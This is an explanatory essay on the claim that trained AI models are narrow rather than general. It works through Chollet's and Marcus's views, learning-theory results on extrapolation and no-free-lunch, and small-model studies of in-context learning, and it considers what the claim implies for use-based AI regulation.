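# The argument that trained AI models are narrow rather than general, and its bearing on regulation

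## The argument, step by step

A trained AI model is a mathematical function containing numbers that a computer has adjusted until the function's outputs match a large set of examples. Some researchers conclude that such a function works only on cases that resemble those examples. In their view, a chatbot that drafts contracts, translates Finnish and debugs software is a specialised tool with an unusually large number of specialities. They also argue that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind, misleads the public and lawmakers about what exists.

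The argument starts in mathematics, passes through a definition of intelligence and ends in a recommendation about law:

- Premise 1: a trained model is a fitted function.
- Premise 2: a fitted function works only near its training data.
- Premise 3: general intelligence means coping with what one was not prepared for.
- Conclusion: trained models are narrow, however many tasks they perform.
- Regulatory inference: because these models are narrow, rules should target particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and not general capability.

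Few people defend the whole chain, and some of the firmest defenders of premise 2 end up somewhere else.

### Fitting, weights and the training distribution

Suppose an estate agent has the records of a thousand flats, all between 30 and 120 square metres, and wants a formula that predicts price from floor area. The simplest candidate is price = *a* × area + *b*. The numbers *a* and *b* are the formula's weights, or parameters. A computer starts with arbitrary values for them, measures the average gap between the formula's prices and the recorded ones, adjusts *a* and *b* slightly to shrink that gap, and repeats until it stops shrinking. The result is a fitted model, or function approximator.

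A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained the same way, with billions of weights. Its examples are stretches of text, and the output it has to match is the next word or fragment of a word. Later training rewards answers that people or automatic checkers approve of, again by adjusting the weights.

When training ends, the developer freezes the weights. Every user can then use the same model the developer tested, and their conversations do not change it. Developers could keep updating the weights on new data, but that costs money and tends to damage what the model learned earlier.

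The training distribution is the range of examples, together with their frequencies, from which the developer drew the training data. For the estate agent it is ordinary flats in one town, many of them around 60 square metres and few around 115. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes the usual goal of machine learning as accurate prediction on new examples "drawn from the same underlying population". A flat of 75 square metres that the agent has never seen is such an example. A castle of 2,000 square metres is out of distribution, meaning unlike what the training distribution would produce. The formula still returns a price for the castle, but no records of similar buildings were used to fit it. The price will still be accurate if castle prices happen to follow the same straight line as flat prices. Premise 2 is, in effect, that nobody should count on such luck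 with the functions inside today's models.

### Chollet's curves and databases

The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), by François Chollet and Matthew Watson, contains the strongest recent statement of premises 1 and 2. Chollet created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks (the layered functions behind nearly all current AI), and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests for machines.

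*Deep Learning with Python* first explains, in "Fundamentals of ML", why fitting works at all. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels can take 256 to the power of 784 forms, very few of which look like a handwritten digit. The digits occupy a connected region, called a manifold, in which a 3 can morph into an 8 through intermediate shapes that all still look like digits. During training, the network's smooth curve comes to roughly follow this manifold, so a new digit falls between digits the network was trained on, and the network handles it by interpolating between them.

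An exercise in the same chapter trains a network on pictures of digits with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 4 may carry the label 9. The network still learns to reproduce the training labels, but its performance on held-out pictures never improves. Chollet and Watson infer that the ability to generalise comes more from the structure of the data than from the model, and that interpolation needs training examples that cover the region densely.

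In a later chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet argues that this limits what a model can do. A deep learning model is a parametric curve, a curve whose shape is set by the weights. Such a curve can only store information, so Chollet calls it a kind of database. It is static because the weights no longer change, and a static database can only be used for retrieval. If an LLM is asked to explain how to sort a list in Python in the voice of a pirate, by this account it retrieves the sorting instructions and the style, then applies the style to the instructions. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT answered that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The web is full of versions of that trick question in which the weights are equal, and the model retrieved the stock answer.

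In-context learning looks like a counterexample. A user puts a few examples of a task in the prompt, and the LLM continues correctly without any change to its weights. Chollet replies that the model is retrieving and reapplying one of millions of small text-processing programs it memorised in training. On his account, the model fails when no stored program fits, so its success depends on how familiar the task is rather than how difficult. A simpler explanation is that the model works out the task from the examples. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on familiar tasks, so only a task with no near equivalent in the training data can distinguish them. To be sure a task meets that condition, an experimenter has to know what the training data contained.

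Chollet's second objection is that neural networks are inexact. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of sums written out as digits becomes very accurate but never perfect, because it interpolates between sums it has seen and does not learn the procedure of carrying. He argues that smooth transformations work well for perception but poorly for step-by-step logic.

He then sorts generalisation into three kinds:

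- Local generalisation is coping with new inputs that vary in ways the training data covered thoroughly, such as a new photograph of a cat in different light.
- Broad generalisation is coping with surprises that nobody anticipated, inside one broad domain. His examples are a car that can handle any situation on the road and a robot that can walk into a strange kitchen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalisation is adapting to situations unlike any met before, from little new data or none.

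To land a rocket on the moon by curve fitting, Chollet says, a network would need data from tens of thousands or even millions of launches, whereas people worked out the physics and needed one or a few. He calls what deep learning does local generalization and what humans do extreme generalization. He thinks even the strangest situation is a new arrangement of familiar pieces, and that intelligence means extracting those pieces from experience and recombining them on the spot. His charge against trained models is that they have the pieces but cannot recombine them once training is over.

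Later in the same chapter, Chollet qualifies this criticism. He writes that "everything changed" in 2024 because of test-time adaptation, which is any search, reasoning or further training that a system does on the problem at hand after its ordinary training has ended. Some systems adjust a few weights using the examples in the test question. Others keep their weights fixed and search through many possible chains of reasoning or candidate programs for one that fits. In December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model that uses search. After its results on the first ARC-AGI test, Chollet credited it with the first signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", his term for the ability to handle the unfamiliar.

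Chollet hedged this at once. The chapter objects that o3 used enormous amounts of computing on each puzzle and still failed some that people find easy. In a January 2025 remark collected on Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet says that passing the test shows fluid intelligence above zero, but not much about how far above. In 2026 he still said, in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, that models hold more knowledge than any reader but have "very low ability to recombine that knowledge at test time". Some of the chapter's flat statements about what no model can do are now dated, given the 62.7% score on the newest version of his test reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

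Because of test-time adaptation, the argument also depends on what "the model" means. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that plays unfamiliar games by trying short bursts of moves. It then writes the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and any reusable scripts into files that it consults later. The system does not train its weights on the test games. The fitted function is as static as Chollet says, but the function and its harness (the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions) together end the game with information they lacked at the start. Premise 2 could therefore be true of the function without being true of the whole system.

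### Why many tasks need not add up to generality

Premise 3 is older than LLMs. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) contrasts two definitions from the early decades of AI, the first based on skill and the second on the ability to acquire skill. Marvin Minsky defined the field in 1968 as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence in a human. John McCarthy's view, in a later paraphrase, was that machines should do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

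Chollet sides with McCarthy because a developer can give a program skill without making it generally intelligent. With near-infinite data, even a crude program that finds the most similar recorded situation and copies the move could play a video game better than any person, but if someone changed a rule, the developer would have to start again. When a human plays chess well, we may infer general intelligence, since no one is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that would be useful elsewhere. We can't infer the same of a machine that acquired the skill in another way. Chollet therefore measures intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to master a new task. By this measure, giving a program a thousand skills in this way makes it no more general than giving it one, which is how the argument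 gets from premise 3 to "however many tasks they perform".

The term AGI has both ideas in it. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces its popularity to researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s who disliked their field's turn to single tasks, as with the chess computer Deep Blue. Some people now use it for a machine that does most of what people do, others for one that could learn to do anything people do. The definitions that Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* compares all ask, openly or by implication, for performance across many domains, adaptation to change, and solutions to problems outside the training data. A system might have the first of these without the other two, and the argument says that current models are in exactly that position.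 (Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, holds that human intelligence is itself specialised, which would leave premise 3 with no example to point to.)

### Three levels of novelty

The claim that a model "cannot go beyond its training data" can mean very different things. Take a model trained only on records of ordinary chess games.

A chess model constantly faces positions that no recorded game contains. Each is a new example of a known task. A model that could not handle new examples would be a lookup table, and nobody in this dispute thinks modern networks are lookup tables. Chollet, for one, already credits them with local generalisation. But some new examples are much stranger than others, and a model that copes well with normal middlegames might fail on a board with six knights a side.

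The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus built his case on failures of this sort. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Leah Hoffmann, he recalls training small networks in 1998 to return whatever number they received. He trained them only on even numbers, written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a 1 in the last place. The task was the same, but the odd numbers lay outside the training distribution.

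If chess keeps the same board and pieces but whoever delivers checkmate loses, the model faces a new task in a known domain. Here, "cannot go beyond its training data" means that the model will keep trying to deliver checkmate and cannot adjust after reading a few sample games played under the new rule. The abilities in question are in-context learning and test-time adaptation.

The last case is a task in a new domain, such as scheduling a hospital's operating theatres. Here the sentence means that training in other domains does not improve the model's performance in this one, so there is no transfer. (Training in one domain can also worsen performance in another, which is called negative transfer.) The sentence may also mean that the model could not learn scheduling from scratch at any reasonable speed. These levels correspond only loosely to Chollet's local, broad and extreme generalisation,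 which also depend on how much data a system needs to adapt.

The levels shift if the model is an LLM instead of a chess model. An LLM's training text probably includes chess games, the rules of variants in which one tries to lose, and papers on hospital scheduling, so all three requests may now be new examples of known tasks. Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, says in an interview excerpted on LessWrong as *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* that LLMs are good at combining remembered things in interesting ways but cannot extrapolate outside the training distribution. He adds that the distribution is so big, with so many ways of interpolating inside it, that the limits this sets are not yet known. Howard thus grants LLMs a kind of recombination, which Chollet says models lack.

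A reply in the same LessWrong discussion asks what could still count as outside the training distribution if "inside" covers everything anyone has written and every abstract recombination of it. After any failure, one can claim that the model must have strayed outside. Another forum comment, *Do we have good reason to think this particular deficit is unable to be remedied*, says that what lies outside a distribution depends on which larger distribution is meant. This is awkward for premise 2, because no result could count against it unless its defenders can say before a test how far the task lies from the training data.

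### Other versions, and the step to policy

Marcus emphasises rare cases. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he discusses a driverless car that crashed into an overturned double trailer. The system had no stock of pictures of trailers lying on their sides, so it may not have recognised this one. A person needs no such pictures, because people know the rule "don't run into big things". Marcus thinks that neural networks have no good way of acquiring rules that abstract, and he would combine them with classical AI, which manipulates explicit symbols. He has argued since 1998 that training distributions limit how neural networks generalise, though in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* he says only that generalisations "tend to break down" outside the distribution. He does not think AGI is an illusion. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs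 are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he doubts that LLMs will deliver the promised revolution but thinks that AGI could.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues that people do most of the thinking for LLMs. People supply the training data, architecture, training task, choice of problems and prompt, while the machine only adjusts parameters. He calls this imbalance "anthropogenic debt". For him, general intelligence has to cover the full range of human problem solving, including problems that can be solved only by seeing them in a new way. His example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off. One could try arrangements for a very long time, or notice that every domino covers one square of each colour while the missing corners had the same colour,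 so the answer is no. Roitblat says current models can repeat that solution because people have published it, but could not find such an insight where no answer is known.

Roitblat also denies that any benchmark could show otherwise, because a right answer does not reveal the method that produced it. Chollet, who designs benchmarks for this purpose, disagrees. Roitblat's position is harder to refute with test scores than Chollet's, but for the same reason test scores can do little to support it.

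Many specialists had similar doubts not long ago. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a March 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which surveyed 475 experts. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up the approaches of the time was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Someone could share that forecast about scaling without believing that models work only near their training data.

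Several writers defend the policy step. Roitblat writes that current models are too basic, and too dependent on people, to pose the risks that worry governments, and that "regulations based on misunderstanding will be either ineffective or harmful". He expects the danger to come from stupid machines and credulous users. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* argues that AGI is an ill-defined thought exercise that distracts policymakers from clearer, achievable goals. Milton Mueller's article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in its subtitle.

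Marcus starts from the same technical premises but makes a different argument about policy. He argues that if a model cannot grasp abstract principles, nobody can instruct it not to lie or discriminate and expect it to comply, so its narrowness is itself a reason for concern.

Moving from "these models are narrow" to "rules should target particular uses" requires the further assumption that the harms worth regulating come from particular uses and not from the breadth of what a model can do. A model could be narrow in Chollet's sense, with every skill acquired from training data, and still have the skills of both a chemist and a burglar.

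## What learning theory proves about fitted functions

Several theorems bear on premise 2, that a fitted function works only near its training data. Most of them guarantee that a model will succeed if a certain condition holds. When the condition doesn't hold, there is no guarantee. People often take this as proof that the model will fail, but it may still succeed.

### A guarantee inside a box

The best-known theorem about neural networks, the universal approximation theorem, applies to networks with a single hidden layer. Such a network forms many weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a fixed S-shaped curve, and adds up the results using a further set of weights. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for any continuous function on the unit cube (the set of inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1) and any tolerance,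 say 0.001, some network of this kind stays within that tolerance of the function at every point of the cube. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that any continuous, bounded curve that isn't flat can replace the S-shaped one, and any closed and bounded region can replace the cube.

Cybenko's theorem proves only that a suitable network exists. It puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and the proof doesn't show that training on a finite set of examples would find the right ones. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the theorem to call neural networks a "universal" tool, unlike linear regression, which suits only linear relationships. That is a fair description of the functions a network could represent before it is trained, but the argument for narrowness is about what it does after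 training.

The theorem guarantees nothing about inputs outside the chosen region. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023) points out that the usual versions allow errors to grow exponentially or even faster as the inputs get larger. Hornik also has a version for unbounded inputs, but it limits only the average error, with each input weighted by how often it occurs, so a network could satisfy it and still make very large errors on rare inputs.

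A polynomial that closely matches a function on one interval can be far off outside it. For example, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 is a standard approximation to sin x near zero. Between 0 and 1.5, its error is largest at 1.5, where it gives about 1.001 and the true value is 0.997. At x = 2π, sin x is 0, but the polynomial gives about 46.5. A user who had checked it only between 0 and 1.5 would have had no warning of this. Infinitely many functions agree with the sine on that interval and differ from it elsewhere, so data from the interval can't determine which one is right without a further assumption, such as that the curve repeats.

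### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems look like a much more general argument for premise 2. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning algorithms by their errors on inputs outside the training set, counting each answer as either right or wrong. Loosely, for any two algorithms, each does better than the other on equally many possible targets. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search. Averaged over all possible problems, a program that looks for a peak by walking uphill does no better than one that walks downhill.

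Suppose, for example, that there are only four possible inputs, A, B, C and D, each with a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess those of C and D. There are four possible ways to label C and D. The table shows how many mistakes two learners make, one that guesses 1 for both and one that guesses 1 for C and 0 for D.

| True labels of C and D | Mistakes when guessing 1, 1 | Mistakes when guessing 1, 0 |
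|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total, out of 8 guesses | 4 | 4 |

Any other learner would also get half of them wrong. Whichever label it picks for C, that label is wrong in exactly two of the four completions, and the same goes for D. This is true however the learner uses the labels of A and B. The same reasoning applies with more inputs.

The No Free Lunch theorem applies to human learners as well as machines. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists choosing from the same methods. One picks the method that did best on held-out data, and the other picks the one that did worst. Each scientist is a rule that turns data into predictions, and therefore a learning algorithm. Over all possible targets, each outperforms the other equally often. If the theorem showed that trained models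 are narrow, it would show the same of human scientists, which is why some people use it to argue against the idea of general intelligence.

The theorem is also too strong to support premise 2 for another reason. If input C is almost identical to A, the table stays the same, because the average includes worlds in which near-identical inputs have unrelated labels. Under that average, a model does no better on a new example right next to the training data than on one far away, whereas premise 2 requires that models do work on nearby examples.

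The problem with the no-free-lunch theorems is that they give every possible labelling equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, argue that this explicitly assumes learning is impossible, since what the learner has seen then carries no information about what it hasn't. They still accept the more modest conclusion that any procedure that turns data alone into predictions must have some built-in bias. Wolpert himself uses the equal weighting to show that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is assuming something about which problems will turn up, not to describe the world.

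Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems. Shuffling which value belongs to which input, in any problem in the set, must always produce a problem that is also in the set. A set of route-planning problems, for instance, would have to include maps on which the length of a route had nothing to do with the roads in it. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

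In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe the world's structure in terms of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average over all labellings is therefore an average over noise. Goldblum and colleagues prove, in their own no-free-lunch theorem, that with random labels and enough data, no classifier of limited size can fit appreciably better than guesswork.

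The labels in real datasets are far from random. Goldblum and colleagues used small trained networks to compress the labels of many datasets well below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged the columns of tables on advertising clicks and airline delays into images, and fed these to networks designed for photographs. The tables have no spatial structure, yet the networks came with provable guarantees of good performance on held-out rows. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned much higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate, and so did versions of the model with random, untrained weights. Both real data and neural networks appear to be biased towards simplicity.

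Wolpert had already objected that earlier arguments from complexity merely assume one distribution of problems and then find that some algorithms suit it. His objection is logically correct, but Goldblum and colleagues give evidence that the assumption holds for the kinds of data people collect, and evidence is also our only basis for believing that the sun will rise. Their result helps explain why one type of learner can master many different problems when it gets data on each, but it doesn't give a case against premise 2. They themselves distinguish it from the question of how a trained model handles inputs from a different source than its training data.

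### When the test data come from somewhere else

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take up that question directly. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users (the source domain) and then given to a new user, whose mail is different (the target domain). They bound the error on the new mail from above:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + sampling term + λ

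The source error is how often the filter is wrong on the mail of existing users.

The divergence measures how different the old and new mail are, as far as filters of this type can detect. Two such filters might disagree on 5% of the old mail and 25% of the new, a gap of 20 percentage points. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair of filters produces. One can estimate it without knowing which of the new messages are spam, because it depends only on how often filters disagree with each other.

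The sampling term covers the error from making that estimate with a limited number of messages. It equals 4 × √((2*d* log 2*m* + log(2/δ)) / *m*), where *m* is the number of unlabelled messages from each domain and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension, *d*, is the size of the largest set of messages that filters of this type can label in every possible way. The term shrinks as *m* grows and is larger for more flexible filters, which have a higher *d*.

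Finally, λ is the smallest combined source and target error that any single filter of this type could achieve. If the new user considers newsletters spam and everyone else wants them, λ is large, and more training on the old mail will not help.

The proof compares the trained filter with the best joint filter, the one that achieves λ. The trained filter can be wrong on the new mail only where the joint filter is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new mail exceeds their rate on the old mail by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on the old mail only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. With a source error of 3%, a largest gap of 20 points and a λ of 2%, the new user can expect an error rate of at most 25%, ignoring the sampling term.

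The bound sets a maximum, so the filter's error rate might still be only 3%. A large divergence removes the guarantee that the filter will work, but premise 2 requires a guarantee that it will fail.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example in which the bound is useless. A network learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs that all happen to have a red top-left pixel, and is then shown a cat with a yellow pixel in that corner. Nobody expects it to fail, yet the divergence can be at its maximum, because that one pixel perfectly separates the old pictures from the new ones. However, the training data don't rule out failure, because every training picture also fits a rule that labels cats and dogs correctly when the pixel is red and swaps the labels when it is yellow.

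The proposed solution is sparsity, a preference for rules that depend on few features of the input. Suppose the true rule uses at most *k* of the *n* features, and the learner considers only rules that do the same. Let *d* be the VC dimension of the rules once the features are fixed. If the number of training examples is roughly proportional to (*d* + *k* log *n*)/ε, it is very likely that every such rule that fits them has an error of at most ε. The guarantee covers the training distribution and any test distribution that matches it on the features used by the true rule and the learned one. The two distributions may differ so completely on all other features that no test picture could have appeared in training.

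So "near" in premise 2 has to mean near in the features that the correct output depends on. A picture can be near in this sense even if it is out of distribution by any overall measure. In Marcus's experiment with even numbers, the correct output depends on a digit that never varied in training, so the guarantee doesn't cover odd numbers. A preference for sparse rules would also favour the wrong rule, "always put 0 in the last place", because it uses no features at all.

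### What "interpolation" means

Chollet and Howard both describe trained models as interpolating. With one input, such as floor area, interpolating means filling in between known cases. With many inputs, researchers often define it using the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, the hull has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction for a new point counts as interpolation if the point is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside.

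*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that today's models hardly ever interpolate by that definition. The paper cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero unless there are more than about 2^(*d*/2)/*d* training points. That threshold is already about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and Chollet's pictures of digits have 784 dimensions.

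Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues checked three standard image collections. In each, the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they used more pixels. They then repeated the test on the features that a trained image network computes, in case interpolation happens there. With 10 of the 512 features, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, lay inside the hull. The share was 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

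Balestriero and colleagues found that Chollet's manifolds don't keep new points inside the hull, even when the data lie on a single curved line. For example, the hull of a thousand training points on a circle is the thousand-sided polygon formed by joining neighbouring points with straight segments. Every new point on the circle lies outside that polygon, however close it is to its neighbours. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the similar observation that in high dimensions most of the volume lies near the boundary, so even new examples from the training distribution require extrapolation.

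So the claim that models succeed because they stay inside the convex hull is false. Chollet's claim could still be true, because he says a network interpolates along the manifold, which on the circle means moving along the curve from one training point to the next. According to *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the hull but not too far from it, with an extent of extrapolation of about 27% of the hull's diameter.

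Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership doesn't predict how well a model will do, and that seems right. Ordinary image classifiers disprove the slogan "models can only interpolate" under the precise definition of interpolation. The slogan may well be true under Chollet's looser definition, but testing it requires measuring distance along a manifold that nobody can write down for text.

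### Past the edge of the data

How well a model extrapolates may depend on its design, if not on hull membership. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) accepts the point about high dimensions and summarises earlier work as showing that extrapolation depends strongly on the model's structure. The clearest theory of this is about networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

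*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the output of a two-layer ReLU network settles into a straight line in any direction from the origin. The proof covers an idealised network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitesimally small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the output straightened almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, so the networks failed there on squares, cosines and square roots, which they had fitted well within the range. A ReLU network trained on the estate agent's flats would price the castle by extending a nearly straight line.

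This theorem proves premise 2 for one kind of network and for targets that curve. The same mathematics gives the opposite result when the target is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. The network then converges on the right answer everywhere, including arbitrarily far away. Errors outside the training range were much larger when Xu and colleagues held one input constant in training or restricted some inputs to negative values.

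They used this to explain why graph neural networks, which work on networks of points and links, can sometimes handle graphs much larger than any in training. One way to find the shortest route to a town is to add each neighbouring town's distance from the start to the length of the road connecting the two, then take the smallest total. The addition is linear, but taking the smallest is not. If the designer builds that nonlinear step into the network, the network only has to learn the linear part, and it then copes with new sizes and shapes of graph and with road lengths outside the training range. If the designer leaves the step out, the network can still approximate it inside the training range but goes wrong beyond it. In both cases the task stays the same and only the examples are new. Roitblat could also fairly point out that a person supplied the crucial step.

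The same thing happens with waves. In the experiments of *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020), standard networks trained on points from a sine curve fit the points but don't learn that the curve repeats. The paper proposes a unit called Snake, which adds a repeating wave to a straight line, and proves a "universal extrapolation theorem": a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over an unlimited range. Like Cybenko's theorem, this guarantees that the right weights exist, but training still has to find them. In the experiments of *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022), it often didn't. When the network could adjust the wave's frequency, training tended to push it as high as it would go, and the network failed to learn even the Snake function itself.

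Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, study how far a model can extrapolate when nobody has built the answer into it. Standard error bounds add a penalty for the distance between training and test distributions, and no amount of training data reduces that penalty. Yet in scientific applications, the error outside the training range often shrinks as the data grow. The three researchers explain this for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them around every point, and whose behaviour in one place determines their behaviour elsewhere.

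The sine is one of these functions, and the polynomial that gave 46.5 at 2π failed because it had too few terms. Continuing the same series to the x²¹ term brings the error at 2π below 0.0001, although every coefficient comes from the behaviour of the sine at the single point x = 0. With measured data, however, small measurement errors can grow exponentially as one extrapolates further from the data.

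Adcock and colleagues prove that stable extrapolation is possible for functions of many variables. They train on inputs between −1 and 1 and test in a larger box. The error goes to zero everywhere in the larger box as the number of noise-free training examples grows. The maximum size of the box depends on how smooth the function is, and variables with little influence can go much further outside the training range than the rest. In their experiments, a plain network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and a more specialised one learned to solve equations of fluid flow. In both cases, the error outside the training range kept falling with more data, but more slowly than the error inside it.

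This theorem is a direct counterexample to premise 2 as a universal statement about fitted functions, but its reach is limited. Its networks come from families constructed to imitate polynomials. Its smoothness assumption suits many equations in physics, but nobody has a comparable assumption for predicting the next word of a contract.

### How much of premise 2 is a theorem

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) contains the general result nearest to premise 2. If every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, then training eventually reveals every distinction that a test could depend on. If training excludes some inputs, learning can fail, even when training covers infinitely many others. For some such training distributions, given any learner and any number of examples, there is a target that the learner gets wrong. Two targets may agree on every input the learner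 could see and differ on the rest, and then no learner, human or artificial, can use the data to tell them apart.

In that theorem, the target is chosen after the learner, specifically to defeat it. A learner whose built-in preferences suit the actual target can still succeed far from its data, as ReLU networks do when the target is a straight line. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that a fitted function has no guarantee away from its data unless some assumption connects its training data to the new inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly says that the field's purpose is to make such assumptions explicit, "not to promise distribution-free extrapolation". The claim that a model works only near its training data is stronger, and for any particular model only tests can support it.

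For an LLM, even what counts as an input is open to dispute. The input is a whole prompt, and a fixed function of prompts can itself be a learning algorithm, which is one reading of in-context learning. A prompt could then be a familiar kind of input even if the task in it is new. None of these theorems shows whether training produces such a function. To find out, researchers have trained small models on data they control completely.

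## Small models trained on known data: what they learn from a prompt

Some researchers train small models from scratch, using only data they generate themselves, so they know exactly which tasks are new to the model. They can therefore test Chollet's claim that in-context learning only retrieves memorised programs. Most of these models are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all LLMs, but their prompts contain numbers or strings of letters instead of sentences.

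### How a function with fixed weights can learn

A spreadsheet's trend-line formula never changes, but it gives different lines for different tables of data. A trained model can work the same way. If its input is a few examples and a question, or query, its fitted function has to turn them into an answer. A general method for doing that is a learning procedure.

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how one layer of a transformer can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. Gradient descent is the standard name for the repeated small adjustments that fitted the estate agent's formula. Take the simplest possible formula, prediction = *w* × *x*, with *w* starting at 0. Call the examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and let the error be half the sum of the squared gaps between predictions and correct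 outputs. One step of gradient descent then gives

*w* = step size × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …)

Suppose the step size is 0.2 and the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). The sum is 1×2 + 2×4 = 10, so *w* is 2, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 6. If the prompt contains (1, −5) and (2, −10) instead, the sum is −25, *w* is −5, and the prediction for the same query is −15.

Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. An attention layer can make the same predictions without computing *w*. It multiplies each example's input by the query to get a score, multiplies the example's output by that score, and adds up the results. For the first prompt, the scores are 3 and 6, and 0.2 × (3×2 + 6×4) = 6. Von Oswald and colleagues used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that standard attention uses to rescale the scores.

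The layer used the same weights to give answers for slopes of 2 and −5, and neither slope is stored in them. A static function can therefore do more than look up stored answers. Chollet could reply that the layer retrieves a procedure, which his account of memorised programs allows. But this procedure works for any slope, so we learn little from calling it retrieval about how far from its training data the model will work.

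The procedure doesn't work for all inputs, though. A step size of 0.2 is exactly right for inputs of 1 and 2, because 1² + 2² = 5 and 0.2 is one fifth. Given (1, 2) and (3, 6), which also have a slope of 2, the layer would return 0.2 × (2 + 18) = 4. Several layers taking smaller steps would do better. With a step size of 0.05, the first three layers give estimates of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 for those two examples, and later estimates keep approaching 2. Large enough inputs would still make the estimates overshoot further with every layer.

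This only shows that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer on random problems with ten inputs each, generating new problems at every training step. Apart from a difference in scale, the trained weights closely matched the ones they had worked out by hand. On inputs outside the training range, the layer's errors also grew just as those of gradient descent did with a step size tuned to that range. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proved that a single layer of linear attention can do no better than one step of gradient descent on problems of this sort.

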